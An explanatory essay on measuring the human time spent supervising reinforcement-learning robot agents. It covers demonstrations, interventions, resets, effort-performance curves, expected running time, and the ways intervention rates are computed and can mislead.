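# Measuring the human cost of supervising reinforcement-learning agents

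## How people supervise a learning agent and where their time goes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent can in principle learn without people, but in practice they help it, especially when it controls a physical robot. They demonstrate the task, mark attempts as successes or failures, take the controls when something goes wrong, and reset the equipment for the next attempt. Researchers call this human-in-the-loop learning. It can make training faster and safer, but it takes up working time, and measuring that time requires first knowing how people spend it.

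Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, sorted human input into demonstration, intervention and evaluation, where evaluation means judging whether the agent is performing correctly. These categories leave out chores such as resetting the robot, which take up much of an operator's time but teach the agent nothing.

### A ring and a peg

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) used a simulated "peg insertion" task in which a robot arm must grasp a ring from a random position and thread it over a fixed cylinder. The robot tends to go wrong when grasping the ring and when placing it over the cylinder.

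The agent here is the program that moves the arm. At each timestep, it receives the current state (the arm's joint angles and the ring's position and orientation) and outputs one action, which consists of a movement and rotation of the gripper and a command to open or close it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, and ends when the ring is on the peg or after 175 timesteps. Each timestep is one action by whoever is in control, so a person who steers the arm through 20 actions has spent 20 timesteps. Several metrics measure human time in timesteps.

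Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. The simplest choice for the peg task is 1 when the ring is in place and 0 at every other timestep. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Most algorithms maximise the expected value of a discounted return, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at timestep t and γ is slightly below 1. Discounting makes earlier successes worth more. If γ were 0.99, a ring seated at timestep 90 would count for about 0.40, and one seated at timestep 170 for about 0.18.

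### Help given offline

People do some supervision before training starts, or at a desk with recordings. The most common form is the demonstration. For the peg task, Hoque and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations from a human supervisor, which gave 2,687 state-action pairs, or about 90 timesteps per demonstration. A program can then fit a policy to those pairs as it would to any other labelled data, with no more work from the person. This method is called behaviour cloning.

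Stored labels are a second kind of offline help. Camera images don't include a reward, so a person has to provide labeled examples of success. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this for HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms on assembly work. An operator steers the robot to collect typically 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images then provides the reward. If the classifier makes mistakes, the operator may collect more examples.

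People can also supervise by watching two recorded clips of behaviour and picking the better one, without ever touching the robot. A program then infers a reward function that agrees with many such choices. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) mention these pairwise preferences both as an addition to offline demonstrations and as something a system can request while it learns.

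### Why the person has to come back

An agent that has only copied demonstrations tends to compound its mistakes. The first may be small, such as gripping the ring slightly off centre. But the demonstrator never held the ring like that, so the next state is unlike the training data and the agent's next action is closer to a guess. That action takes the agent even further from the training data.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a worst-case bound on the mistakes an imitation-learning policy makes when it runs on its own. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visited, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in expectation over an episode of T timesteps. With T = 175 and ε = 0.001, the policy would make an expected 0.175 mistakes per episode along the demonstrator's path,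 but up to about 31 along its own. On some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

The remedy is to train the policy on the states its own actions lead to. If ε is the error rate in those states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where T is the episode length and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, as with a ring that has only been nudged, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the ring is knocked off the table, the expert may be unable to recover it, and then u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

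Nobody can list these states in advance because they depend on the policy, which changes as it trains. This makes the hours of supervision hard to count, and it is why interactive supervision exists.

### Who decides when the person steps in

Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
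2. The policy runs. For every state it visits, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
3. The new pairs of state and action join the old ones, and the program trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best on a validation test is the result.

An optional setting, β, sets the probability that the expert's action is used at each timestep. It is useful mainly in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise visit states that become irrelevant once it improves.

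DAgger requires a label at every timestep, or 1,750 labels for ten full-length episodes of the peg task. The expert doesn't have to be present during the run and can label a record of it afterwards, but the work is tedious and people do it badly. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that people label badly because they steer by reacting to how the machine responds. If the policy is driving and the person only indicates what they would have done, the machine doesn't respond to them. If control switches randomly between the person and the policy, the machine seems to lag, and people change how they steer.

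Their alternative, HG-DAgger, is human-gated, meaning that the person watches and decides when to intervene. The policy runs until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and manually returns control. In their test car, turning the steering wheel took control and pressing a button gave it back. Each unbroken takeover is an intervention, and only the actions during these takeovers enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues noted that the method does not suit settings where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. It also requires somebody to watch throughout, including the long stretches in which nothing happens, and a count of interventions leaves out that time.

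In robot-gated methods, the system decides when to request help, which it does when an internal signal crosses a threshold. Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, describes this as "on-demand" supervision, in which the person can do other work or help other robots until a request arrives.

SafeDAgger, an early method, requests help when a classifier predicts that the policy's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. The same classifier determines when to return control to the policy, and it can do so too soon, causing many very short takeovers. LazyDAgger requests help in the same way, but once a person has taken over, it compares their actual action with the policy's proposed one and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. This is meant to make interventions fewer and longer. Hoque and colleagues point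 out in the LazyDAgger paper that each switch requires the person to stop other work, take control of the robot and work out what is happening before they can do anything useful.

ThriftyDAgger has two triggers for requesting help, novelty and risk. To detect novelty, a program trains several versions of the policy on resampled data and treats a state as unfamiliar when their actions disagree. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the discounted probability that the current policy will complete the task. A ring wedged against the side of the cylinder, for example, would score high on risk. The supervisor chooses in advance roughly what share of timesteps can involve requests, and the program sets the thresholds to match. Control returns to the robot when its proposed actions are close to the person's and the estimated risk is low.

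The LazyDAgger formulation assumes that the task can pause while control changes hands, which is reasonable for handling a ring on a table but not for driving a car in traffic. The trigger that calls for human help also has to work, because if it misses a failure, there may be nobody watching to notice.

### Copying the person, or learning from reward as well

Policies in the DAgger family learn by imitating the person's actions, and reward plays no part in how they choose an action. (ThriftyDAgger checks for success, but only to estimate risk.) Reinforcement learning can use the same takeovers to learn from reward. In HIL-SERL, the operator watches the robot and corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a kind of 3D mouse, much as in HG-DAgger. The system stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and it draws half of each training batch from each store.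 It uses the success signal to estimate the value of each action in each state, then shifts the policy towards the valuable actions, whoever performed them. The trained policy may therefore do things that the operator never did.

Other methods use corrections differently. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the agent can learn from the takeover even when the person's steering is mediocre. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats corrections as a constraint. A model predicts how a person would correct each component of an action and how consistent those corrections are. The policy must stay close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary.

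The choice affects how operators spend their time. Learning from reward requires a reward signal, which is why the labelled images are needed. It also requires repeated attempts, each of which somebody or something has to set up. The way operators intervene changes too. Luo and colleagues advise HIL-SERL operators to make specific corrections, often at first and less as the policy improves. They also advise against persistently giving long takeovers that end in success, because these lead the program to overestimate the value of its situation and destabilise training.

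### Resetting, preparing, and the whole bill

Software can put the ring back at the start of each episode in a simulator, but on a real bench someone has to lift it off the peg unless a machine can do it. HIL-SERL uses either a scripted motion or the operator's hands, depending on the task. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software suite HIL-SERL builds on, offers another option. A second, "backward" policy is trained to undo the task, so the robot alternates between moving an object to one bin and moving it back. This avoids resetting by hand but takes more preparation, because the backward policy needs its own reward function.

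Preparation is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone starts timing. Researchers at the University of Washington needed a little under three hours to set up the hardware and software when they used SERL for a real peg-insertion task with 3D-printed parts, and they also supplied 20 demonstrations. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still follows this general approach. It starts each of its five manipulation tasks from 20 successful human demonstrations and continues with autonomous practice, which a person corrects through a SpaceMouse.

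| Form of supervision | What the person does | Must they be present while the agent runs? | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task by steering the robot | No, only for the recording | Preparing, acting, resetting between recordings |
| Stored success and failure labels | Produces or marks examples of each outcome | No | Preparing, acting, deciding |
| Comparison of clips | Watches two recordings and picks the better | No, but may have to answer during training | Watching, deciding |
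| Labels on visited states (DAgger) | Gives the right action for each state the policy reached | Live or afterwards, in every round | Watching, deciding |
| Human-gated intervention (HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL) | Monitors the agent, takes over, hands back | Yes, continuously | Watching, deciding, switching, acting |
| Robot-gated intervention (SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger) | Answers requests and steers until the system takes control back | On call | Switching, acting |
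| Resets during training | Returns the robot and objects to a starting position | Yes, unless a script or backward policy does it | Resetting, or preparing the automatic reset |

Newer systems try to remove some of this human work. Lin and colleagues observe that current human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning still needs a skilled operator to monitor training continuously. UniIntervene++ gives that job to a second learning program, which chooses among the policy, a controller that steers back towards a demonstrated path, and a task-specific routine built from ready-made motions. A human can still take over as a safety override, but only if somebody is there to do it. The demonstrated path and the routine must also exist before the system can use them.

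## Why the final return does not show how much help an agent needed

Researchers usually rank reinforcement-learning methods by final return, the average return of the trained policy over a set of test episodes. On a task like peg insertion, this is the success rate. No comparison can do without it, since a policy that needed almost no supervision is useless if it keeps dropping the ring. But it does not show how much help the agent had along the way. The argument for this has three premises:

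1. The final return describes the finished policy. Anyone can measure it by running the policy, without knowing how its makers trained it.
2. Human help can raise the final return.
3. Methods differ in how much human help they use.

Two policies can therefore have the same final return even though one of them took far more human time to train.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premises 2 and 3 need evidence, and one set of experiments supports both. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on robot arms trained on six tasks, including pushing a plug into a socket. SERL and HIL-SERL both started from 20 demonstrations. After eight minutes of training on the plug task, SERL succeeded in none of 50 test episodes, while HIL-SERL, which adds an operator's live corrections, succeeded in all 50. The team's own system, AutoSERL,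 also succeeded in all 50 after eight minutes, with a single demonstration and no operator at the controls. AutoSERL pulls the arm back when the arm strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path. If the arm gets stuck near the socket, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

HIL-SERL and AutoSERL would look equal in a table of success rates. The human time AutoSERL saved is harder to determine, because Liu and colleagues compared minutes of training, not minutes of human work. AutoSERL still needed people to mark successes by hand and to pick the recovery points on the demonstrated path.

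The final score can also rank two methods correctly but miss most of the difference between them. *REVOLVE* (2026) compared automated data collection with human teleoperation on four real-robot tasks. After five rounds of policy updates, average success was 58.5% with automated collection and 45% with teleoperation. But collecting the 400 training trials took 0.50 hours of human time with automated collection and 8.89 hours with teleoperation.

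### Three objections

Judging an agent only by its final return gives human time no weight. This can be reasonable when a robot will work for years, because an extra afternoon of supervision then hardly matters, but nobody can judge whether it is reasonable without knowing the number of hours. In *Res-HIL* (2026), collecting 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for a peg-in-hole task, 45 for fitting a vent and 60 for handling a cable. That is little time for one task, but a laboratory that wanted a hundred such tasks would need 50 to 100 hours of demonstrations before training began.

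Giving every method the same number of environment steps (timesteps of interaction with the task) controls for robot time but not for how long a person steers, though others consider such a comparison fair. The human-in-the-loop methods in *Res-HIL*, for example, all collected steps at the same rate, so equal steps meant equal time on the robot. But during one hour of robot time, an operator might steer for forty minutes or two minutes.

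The number of labels can differ even more widely between methods that run for the same number of steps. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called PAINT in a simulated maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave. Two comparison methods needed a label for every state the agent visited, indicating whether it could still get out, which came to 200,000 labels. PAINT covered the same number of states with 3,260 labels, a 61-fold difference.

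If two methods each get ten hours of human supervision, the one with the higher final return is more efficient at ten hours, but the ranking may not hold at five or twenty.

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Operators supervised a robot in rounds, usually of 50 episodes, placing the objects each time and taking over when the policy failed. In one version of the method, an operator who had rescued a badly failed attempt could also reset the objects and demonstrate the whole task from the same starting position. Each extra demonstration counted as one of the round's episodes, so both versions had the same episode budget. On a task of putting a pen in a holder, the policy trained with the extra demonstrations succeeded 38% of the time after one round, against 14% without them. After two rounds, the success rates were 47% with them and 48% without. Whether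 the extra demonstrations appear to help therefore depends on the round after which the policies are tested.

An equal number of episodes isn't quite an equal number of hours either, because an episode in which the operator steers for two seconds counts as much toward this budget as one in which they steer throughout.

### Effort-performance curves

Researchers can solve this problem by measuring performance at many levels of effort. An effort-performance curve plots performance P(h) against h, the cumulative human effort. Researchers save the policy at intervals during training, test each saved copy without human help, and record how much effort had gone into it by then. Effort can be measured in hours, interventions, labels or human-controlled timesteps, but it should include preparation, so the curve for a method that begins with an hour of demonstrations starts at h = 1 hour.

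There are two ways to read the curve:

- **Fixed budget:** choose an amount of effort H and read off P(H), the performance it buys.
- **Fixed target:** choose a performance level τ and read off the smallest h for which P(h) ≥ τ.

Comparing at a fixed budget and comparing at a fixed target are both standard in the benchmarking of optimisation algorithms, where effort is the number of candidate solutions an algorithm evaluates. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) covers both and also recommends looking at the whole curve, because the best algorithm can depend on the budget. *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing such algorithms, argues for fixed targets because they give a quantity that is easy to interpret. Halving the hours means much the same on any task, whereas a gain of four percentage points may be trivial on one task and very hard to get on another. For human supervision, the choice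 should depend on the situation. A fixed budget suits a team that has an operator for one week, while a fixed target suits a factory that can't use a robot below 95% success.

As an invented example, suppose method A succeeds 80% of the time after 2 hours of human effort and 85% after 10, while method B succeeds 60% of the time after 2 hours and 95% after 10. If both improve linearly between these points, the readings are as follows.

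| Reading | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 2 hours | 80% | 60% | A |
| Success after 10 hours | 85% | 95% | B |
| Hours to reach 80% | 2 or fewer | About 6.6 | A |
| Hours to reach 85% | 10 | About 7.7 | B |
| Hours to reach 90% | Not reached in 10 | About 8.9 | B |

The lines cross at about 7.3 hours and 83% success. A is better for smaller budgets and lower targets, and B is better for larger budgets and higher targets. Someone comparing only the final scores, 85% for A and 95% for B, would conclude that B is better. Each method has only two measurements, so the crossing point depends heavily on the assumption that results follow a straight line between them. A real study would need more measurements in between.

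Real curves can also go down. When Liu and colleagues left AutoSERL's automatic corrections on throughout training for a drawer-opening task, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Researchers who report a fixed-target result should therefore state whether the policy had to reach the target once or stay above it.

### Runs that never reach the target

Training depends on chance, so researchers repeat it several times, and some of the runs may miss the target. Researchers know only that those runs would have needed more effort than they used. *COCO* (2016), a companion paper on the benchmarking platform, therefore leaves the effort a failed run needs undefined, with the effort already spent as a lower bound. *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization* (2020) sets it to infinity. Under either convention, an ordinary average over all the runs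 no longer gives a usable number.

Averaging human effort over only the successful runs can make a method look better because it fails often. Suppose methods A and B each get ten training runs, with a target of 90% and a cap of 10 hours of human effort per run. Two of A's runs reach the target, after 3 hours on average, and all ten of B's do, after 8.9 hours on average. The average over successful runs makes A appear to need about a third as much human effort as B, even though A usually fails.

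*Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) uses a measure that charges for the failures, the expected running time:

ERT = ((r − s) / s) × H + T

Here r is the number of runs, s the number that reached the target, H the cap on each run and T the average effort of the successful runs. The formula gives (8/2) × 10 + 3 = 43 hours for A and 8.9 hours for B. This is the effort for someone who keeps starting new runs until one succeeds. With A, that person would go through four failed runs of 10 hours each for every success.

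For human supervision, 43 hours may be an overestimate, since an operator gets better with practice and can reuse demonstrations from a failed run. The estimate is also rough when there are few runs, because it depends on the ratio of failures to successes, and it is not finite if no run reaches the target. It is safest to report the cap, how many runs reached the target and how much effort each of those took, even if the result is "none of 10 runs within 10 hours".

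Ankile and colleagues report that RLPD, a reinforcement-learning method without live corrections, never passed 90% success on a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg. HIL-SERL passed 90%, but it needed more than ten times as many recorded frames as their own method.

### Success with a person on call

During supervised training, an episode that ends with the ring on the peg counts as a success whether the policy or the human put it there. *HiFun* (2026), which trains robot hands with human corrections, points out that the success rate in its training curves cannot by itself show whether the policy has learned to do the task alone, because each successful correction completes the task. *HiFun* therefore also plots the intervention rate. On all six tasks, that rate fell towards zero within an hour of training.

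The gap between aided and unaided success can be very wide. With an operator ready to take over, the robots in the *Mulligan* experiments completed 98% of 1,009 training episodes on three real tasks. The failures included mistakes the operator couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table. The hardest task was to seat a cable in two clips. When Ankile and colleagues tested the policies on it without help after the last round, their best method seated the cable in only half of the clips. Aided success stayed at or above 90% in every round, even early on when the policies were poor, so it is a weak measure of how good a policy is.

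*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked success and intervention rates during training, then separately tested every method without a person. The hardest task was moving a bag of sand, which changes shape when the robot grips it. Some of the five comparison methods had competitive success rates for parts of the training, while a person was correcting them. Without a person, four of the five succeeded between 4% and 34% of the time. The fifth, SiLRI, reached 66%, and OHP-RL, the paper's own method, reached 68%. That two-point difference could easily be chance, so the more informative finding is that OHP-RL needed substantially fewer interventions late in training.

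Either measure can be appropriate. Aided success may matter most in a warehouse that will always have an operator nearby, and a robot-gated method such as ThriftyDAgger lets the robot keep requesting help after training ends. But the operator then has to spend time helping for as long as the robot is in use, so an aided success rate means little unless the amount of help is also reported.

### PAINT: success plotted against resets

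Xie and colleagues included this idea in their definition of efficiency. Their method, PAINT (proactive agent interventions), deals with states the agent cannot get out of, such as after dropping a peg off the table. An intervention in this work is a reset. The agent's program uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent can still recover, and requests a reset when that estimate falls below one half.

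At each reset, the supervisor also labels the states visited since the previous reset as reversible or irreversible. This takes few labels because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. The supervisor can label the middle state of the recording, discard the half whose labels are now settled, and repeat. In a recording of 500 timesteps, about nine labels are enough to find the first irreversible state.

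The usual way to score such a method is sample efficiency, which adds up how far the policy falls short of the best possible one at every timestep of training. Xie and colleagues add up the shortfall after every intervention instead:

I = Σₖ [J(π\*) − J(πₖ)]

J is the expected discounted return, π\* is the best possible policy and πₖ is the policy after k interventions. The measure is called intervention-efficiency, although a lower value is better. On a graph of return against number of interventions, it's the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the best return. A method scores well if it learns a good policy after few resets, however many timesteps it takes.

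The researchers tested PAINT on four simulated tasks, ran each method with five random seeds and plotted task success against the number of interventions. PAINT used the following amounts of human input:

| Task | What the agent cannot undo | Resets | Labels | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | One every 500 timesteps | 3,260 | 10 |
| Tabletop Organization | Dropping a mug out of bounds | 80 | 1,021 | 100 |
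| Peg Insertion | Dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 | 24 |
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | Flipping onto its back | About 750 to converge | 8,748 | None |

The comparison methods included ordinary reinforcement learning with frequent resets, safe-learning methods that need a label at every timestep, and methods with a backward policy. On the tabletop and peg tasks, PAINT needed far fewer resets than two of these methods. One was Leave No Trace, which triggers a reset when its backward policy fails to restore the starting position, and the other learns to recognise irreversible states without labels. A third, MEDAL, used only 10 resets but made no meaningful progress, so a low intervention count, like a high return, is not enough by itself.

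A variant of PAINT shows the trade-off on a smaller scale. Xie and colleagues replaced the classifier with a trigger based on the agent's estimate of future reward. On the tabletop task, this roughly halved the number of resets but lowered final performance.

The running task shows how much the choice of effort measure matters. PAINT levelled off after around 750 resets, about the same as an idealised version that received a label at every timestep and an immediate reset after every fall. But the idealised version used 3 million labels, some 340 times as many. The reset count also leaves out the demonstrations.

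A program simulating the human supervisor provided the resets and labels, so the experiments count requests for help but don't measure the time a person would spend on them. With invented times of 30 seconds per reset and 5 seconds per label, the 750 resets would take about 6 hours and the 8,748 labels about 12. Most of the human effort would then go into labeling, which the plot leaves out.

### A curve drawn from real human work

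More recently, *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drew such curves with real operators, plotting a two-armed robot's success on three tasks against the number of frames that people had collected. Its policies learn by imitation, not from reward, but the curves work in the same way. Operators watch the policy run and take over when it seems about to fail. They steer the robot back to a familiar position, then complete the current part of the task, which ends the episode. This is meant to teach the policy to back up and try again when it gets into difficulty.

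On the task of putting a shirt on a hanger, the RaC policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 test trials after training on 5 hours of data. Hu and colleagues compared this with an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, which reached 75% with about 89 hours. The three-point difference means little with so few trials, but ALOHA Unleashed used almost 18 times as much data. That gap also reflects a different robot, a different neural network and a somewhat different version of the task. When Hu and colleagues collected full demonstrations on their own robot for comparison, RaC was at least twice as efficient, which is a better estimate of what their way of collecting data contributes.

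Their horizontal axis also leaves out some of the human's time. If the policy completes a run without help, the run joins the training data but does not count against the human budget, although somebody had to watch it. As the policy improves, more runs end this way, so the later part of the curve probably looks steeper than it would if plotted against hours of attendance. A frame of correction also may not be worth the same as a frame of demonstration. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots, and for every one of them interventions had a higher cost than demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task.

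## Counting interventions and the share of time under human control

The simplest measures of human effort come from the training software's record of whether the person or the policy is in control at each timestep. Researchers can count how often the person took over, or add up how long they were in control. Many papers report a single "intervention rate", but researchers compute it in different ways, so the same training run can give quite different numbers.

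### From a record of control to a number

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas. I3L is a system for correcting robots that learn by imitation to do household tasks such as packing books into a basket. An operator watches the policy run and touches a grip to take control. For an episode of T timesteps, numbered from 0, let hₜ be 1 if the operator is in control at timestep t and 0 if the policy is. For example, suppose an episode lasts 100 timesteps and the operator controls timesteps 20–29 and 60–79.

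| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover count | K = h₀ + Σ (1 − hₜ₋₁)hₜ, summed from t = 1 | 2 |
| Intervention fraction | F = (1/T) Σ hₜ | 30% |
| Takeover duration | D = (1/f) Σ hₜ, where f is the number of timesteps per second | 30/f seconds |
| Cumulative share | Human-controlled timesteps in all episodes so far, divided by all timesteps so far | 30% after one episode |

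In the first formula, the product (1 − hₜ₋₁)hₜ equals 1 only when the policy had control at the previous timestep and the person has it now. The sum therefore counts the start of each takeover, which happens here at timesteps 20 and 60. The h₀ term covers an episode that begins with the person in control.

The duration of an intervention measured in timesteps depends on how many actions the robot takes per second. I3L's robots take 30 actions per second, so 30 timesteps is one second of steering. On a robot that takes five actions per second, 30 timesteps would be six seconds.

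None of these numbers is enough by itself to measure the human cost. Counting interventions gives equal weight to a brief nudge and a long rescue. If a person controls the agent for 30% of 100 timesteps, that could be one takeover of 30 timesteps or 30 takeovers of one timestep each, and the 30 short takeovers would interrupt the person far more.

Small technical choices also change the results, even with the same operator and policy. When computing the per-episode measures, Ai and colleagues drop takeovers shorter than 15 timesteps (half a second) but keep those timesteps in the total. With that rule, the example has one takeover and a fraction of 20%. They also count only timesteps that fall within a labelled stage of the task, so their denominator can be smaller than T. Their real robots stay under human control for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds after the operator lets go, which prevents a brief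 loss of contact from splitting one takeover into two but makes every takeover slightly longer.

### Averaging over episodes or over time

A second episode lasts 400 timesteps, and the person controls 20 of them, so its intervention fraction is 5%. The mean of the two fractions is (30% + 5%)/2 = 17.5%. But the person controls 50 of the 500 timesteps overall, so the pooled share is 10%.

The mean is the average of each episode's share of human steering, so every episode has equal weight. The pooled share is total steering time divided by the robot's total running time, so long episodes have more weight. Only the pooled share, multiplied by total running time, gives the total amount of steering. For 500 timesteps, the pooled share of 10% gives the correct 50 timesteps of steering, whereas the mean of 17.5% would give 87.5.

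The two are related by a simple formula:

pooled share = mean fraction + Cov(F, T) / T̄

Here T̄ is the mean episode length and Cov(F, T) is the covariance between an episode's intervention fraction and its length. In the example, the shorter episode had the higher intervention fraction, so the covariance is negative and the pooled share is lower than the mean intervention fraction.

Late in training, the difference can go the other way. Suppose a policy completes nine episodes alone in 50 timesteps each, then struggles in a tenth that lasts 500 timesteps, half of them under human control. The mean fraction is 5%, which makes the robot look almost autonomous, but the pooled share is 26% (250 of 950 timesteps).

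Published "intervention rates" use both calculations. *ReF-HIL* uses the mean of the per-episode fractions. Luo and colleagues also compute a fraction for each episode in their HIL-SERL experiments, then plot a running average over 20 episodes. In their experiments with BEE, Zhao and colleagues use a pooled figure, the share of all control steps during online training that the person took over. The rates from *ReF-HIL* and BEE therefore measure different quantities, and the robots and tasks also differ.

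### Rates that fell during training

HIL-SERL, from 2024, is a well-known example of an intervention rate that fell to zero. Luo and colleagues trained twelve policies on tasks such as seating a memory card in a motherboard, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt over pulleys with two arms. An operator corrected the robot during training on most of these tasks. Live correction was impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the robot learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. The whole training session, including planned stops and computation, took 1 to 2.5 hours for eleven of the policies and 6 hours for the timing belt.

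The intervention rate fell to 0% as training progressed on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it. Takeovers were long at first, when the policy was poor, but later a short correction was usually enough.

Every policy then succeeded in all 100 test trials. The imitation-learning policies that Luo and colleagues trained for comparison, mostly with HG-DAgger, averaged a 49.7% success rate. HG-DAgger's intervention rate did not fall consistently, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers aimed to give HG-DAgger a similar number of interventions per episode to make the comparison fair. An operator with that target intervenes partly to meet it, not only when the robot needs help.

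Training can also be short enough to report in minutes. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained two mobile robots with PVP4Real, a method that uses no reward. When a person takes over with a joystick, the program assigns a high value to the person's action and a low value to the action it replaced, and trains the policy to imitate the person.

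A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a 20-metre corridor while avoiding obstacles and people. That robot and the four-legged Unitree Go2 each learned to follow a person around an empty car park. Each training run lasted 2,000 timesteps, or just under seven minutes of supervision at five timesteps per second, but hardware delays and computation extended the session to up to 15 minutes.

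For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained policies by behaviour cloning on about 2,000 timesteps of human demonstration. They tested each skill in 20 trials. In the corridor, the PVP4Real policy drove straight successfully every time, compared with 25% for behaviour cloning, and avoided moving people 90% of the time, compared with 45%. On the Go2, it followed a person successfully in every trial, including sharp turns nobody had shown it during training, while behaviour cloning failed every sharp-turn trial.

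With behaviour cloning, the person drove for all 2,000 timesteps, but PVP4Real's total includes timesteps when the policy drove and the person only watched, so the person steered for seven minutes at most. The two methods therefore needed about the same supervised time, and PVP4Real needed no more steering than behaviour cloning. Both tasks also required somebody to walk in front of the robot. If that was a second person, the seven minutes don't include their time.

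### I3L by round and by operator

I3L gives the most detailed account because it reports several measures for the same training. Ai and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with three kinds of robot. For each task, in each of four rounds, an operator supervised 25 episodes and a program then retrained the policy on the corrections. The researchers averaged each measure over the episodes in a round, then over the eight tasks with equal weight. Hanging a mug, which takes about 23 seconds, therefore counts as much as preparing breakfast bowls, which takes about two minutes.

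| Measure, averaged over eight tasks | Change from round 1 to round 4 |
|---|---|
| Takeovers per episode | −63.4% |
| Fraction of the episode under human control | −69.5% |
| Takeover duration per episode | −72.0% |

The duration of human control fell by more than the number of takeovers, so a typical takeover was roughly a quarter shorter in round 4 than in round 1. Duration also fell slightly more than the fraction of time under human control, which suggests that episodes became shorter too. These inferences are rough because an average over eight tasks may not reflect any single task.

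In two of the eight tasks, which were simulated, the operator pressed a key to start and end each correction while a program steered. For these tasks, the duration measures how long the program was in control, not manual work.

The average over an episode also doesn't show where people are still needed. Ai and colleagues plotted interventions against progress through the task and found that interventions for picking up the books had fallen substantially by round 4, while those for picking up the basket still showed a clear peak. That plot is more useful than the overall fraction for deciding where to collect more data.

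A smaller study compared three operators from the laboratory, two with experience of remote control and one without. Each supervised three rounds of mug hanging after about 25 practice episodes. They all started with the same policy, and each operator's corrections then trained a separate copy of it. The researchers told them to intervene when failure seemed likely and to hand back control once the robot could continue.

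| Operator | Share in round 1 | Cumulative share after round 3 | Implied share in rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | About 10% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | About 13% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | About 14% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes all rounds had the same number of timesteps. It is lower than the cumulative share because the latter always includes the first round, when the policy was at its worst. The cumulative share is suitable for measuring total human supervision so far, but it is slow to reflect how much help the policy needs now.

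In round 1, the second operator steered for more than twice as large a share of the time as the others, even though all three began with the same policy. With only three operators, it is impossible to tell how much of this difference reflects skill, caution or chance, but it shows how much an intervention rate can depend on who is supervising. Ai and colleagues also note that their measures count only active takeovers, although operators watched throughout.

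### Does a lower rate mean a better policy?

In the HIL-SERL and I3L experiments, intervention rates fell as the policies improved, but the best evidence of improvement came from separate tests without human help. I3L's policies succeeded in 93.9% of those tests on average, up from 25.6% before the corrections.

The rate alone is ambiguous because it depends on the person as well as the policy. A rough model makes this clear:

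takeovers = (times the policy gets into trouble) × (chance that the operator steps in) + (unnecessary takeovers)

Suppose a policy gets into trouble 20 times in 100 episodes. An alert operator who steps in 90% of the time makes 18 takeovers. If the same operator is tired a week later and steps in only 60% of the time, they make 12. The count has fallen by a third, although the policy hasn't changed. An operator may also step in less often after learning, for example, that a wobble near the peg usually corrects itself. That is a useful improvement in the operator, but it lowers the count without any change in the policy.

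Operators sometimes reduce their help on purpose, as Luo and colleagues advise. This is sensible training practice, but part of the decline in human intervention then comes from the procedure rather than from the agent improving.

Easier starting positions have a similar effect. Suppose a policy needs help in 10% of episodes when the ring starts close to the peg and in 50% when it starts far away. If half the starts are close, it needs help in 30% of episodes. If the person resetting the equipment gradually comes to favour convenient positions and 80% of starts are close, it needs help in only 18%.

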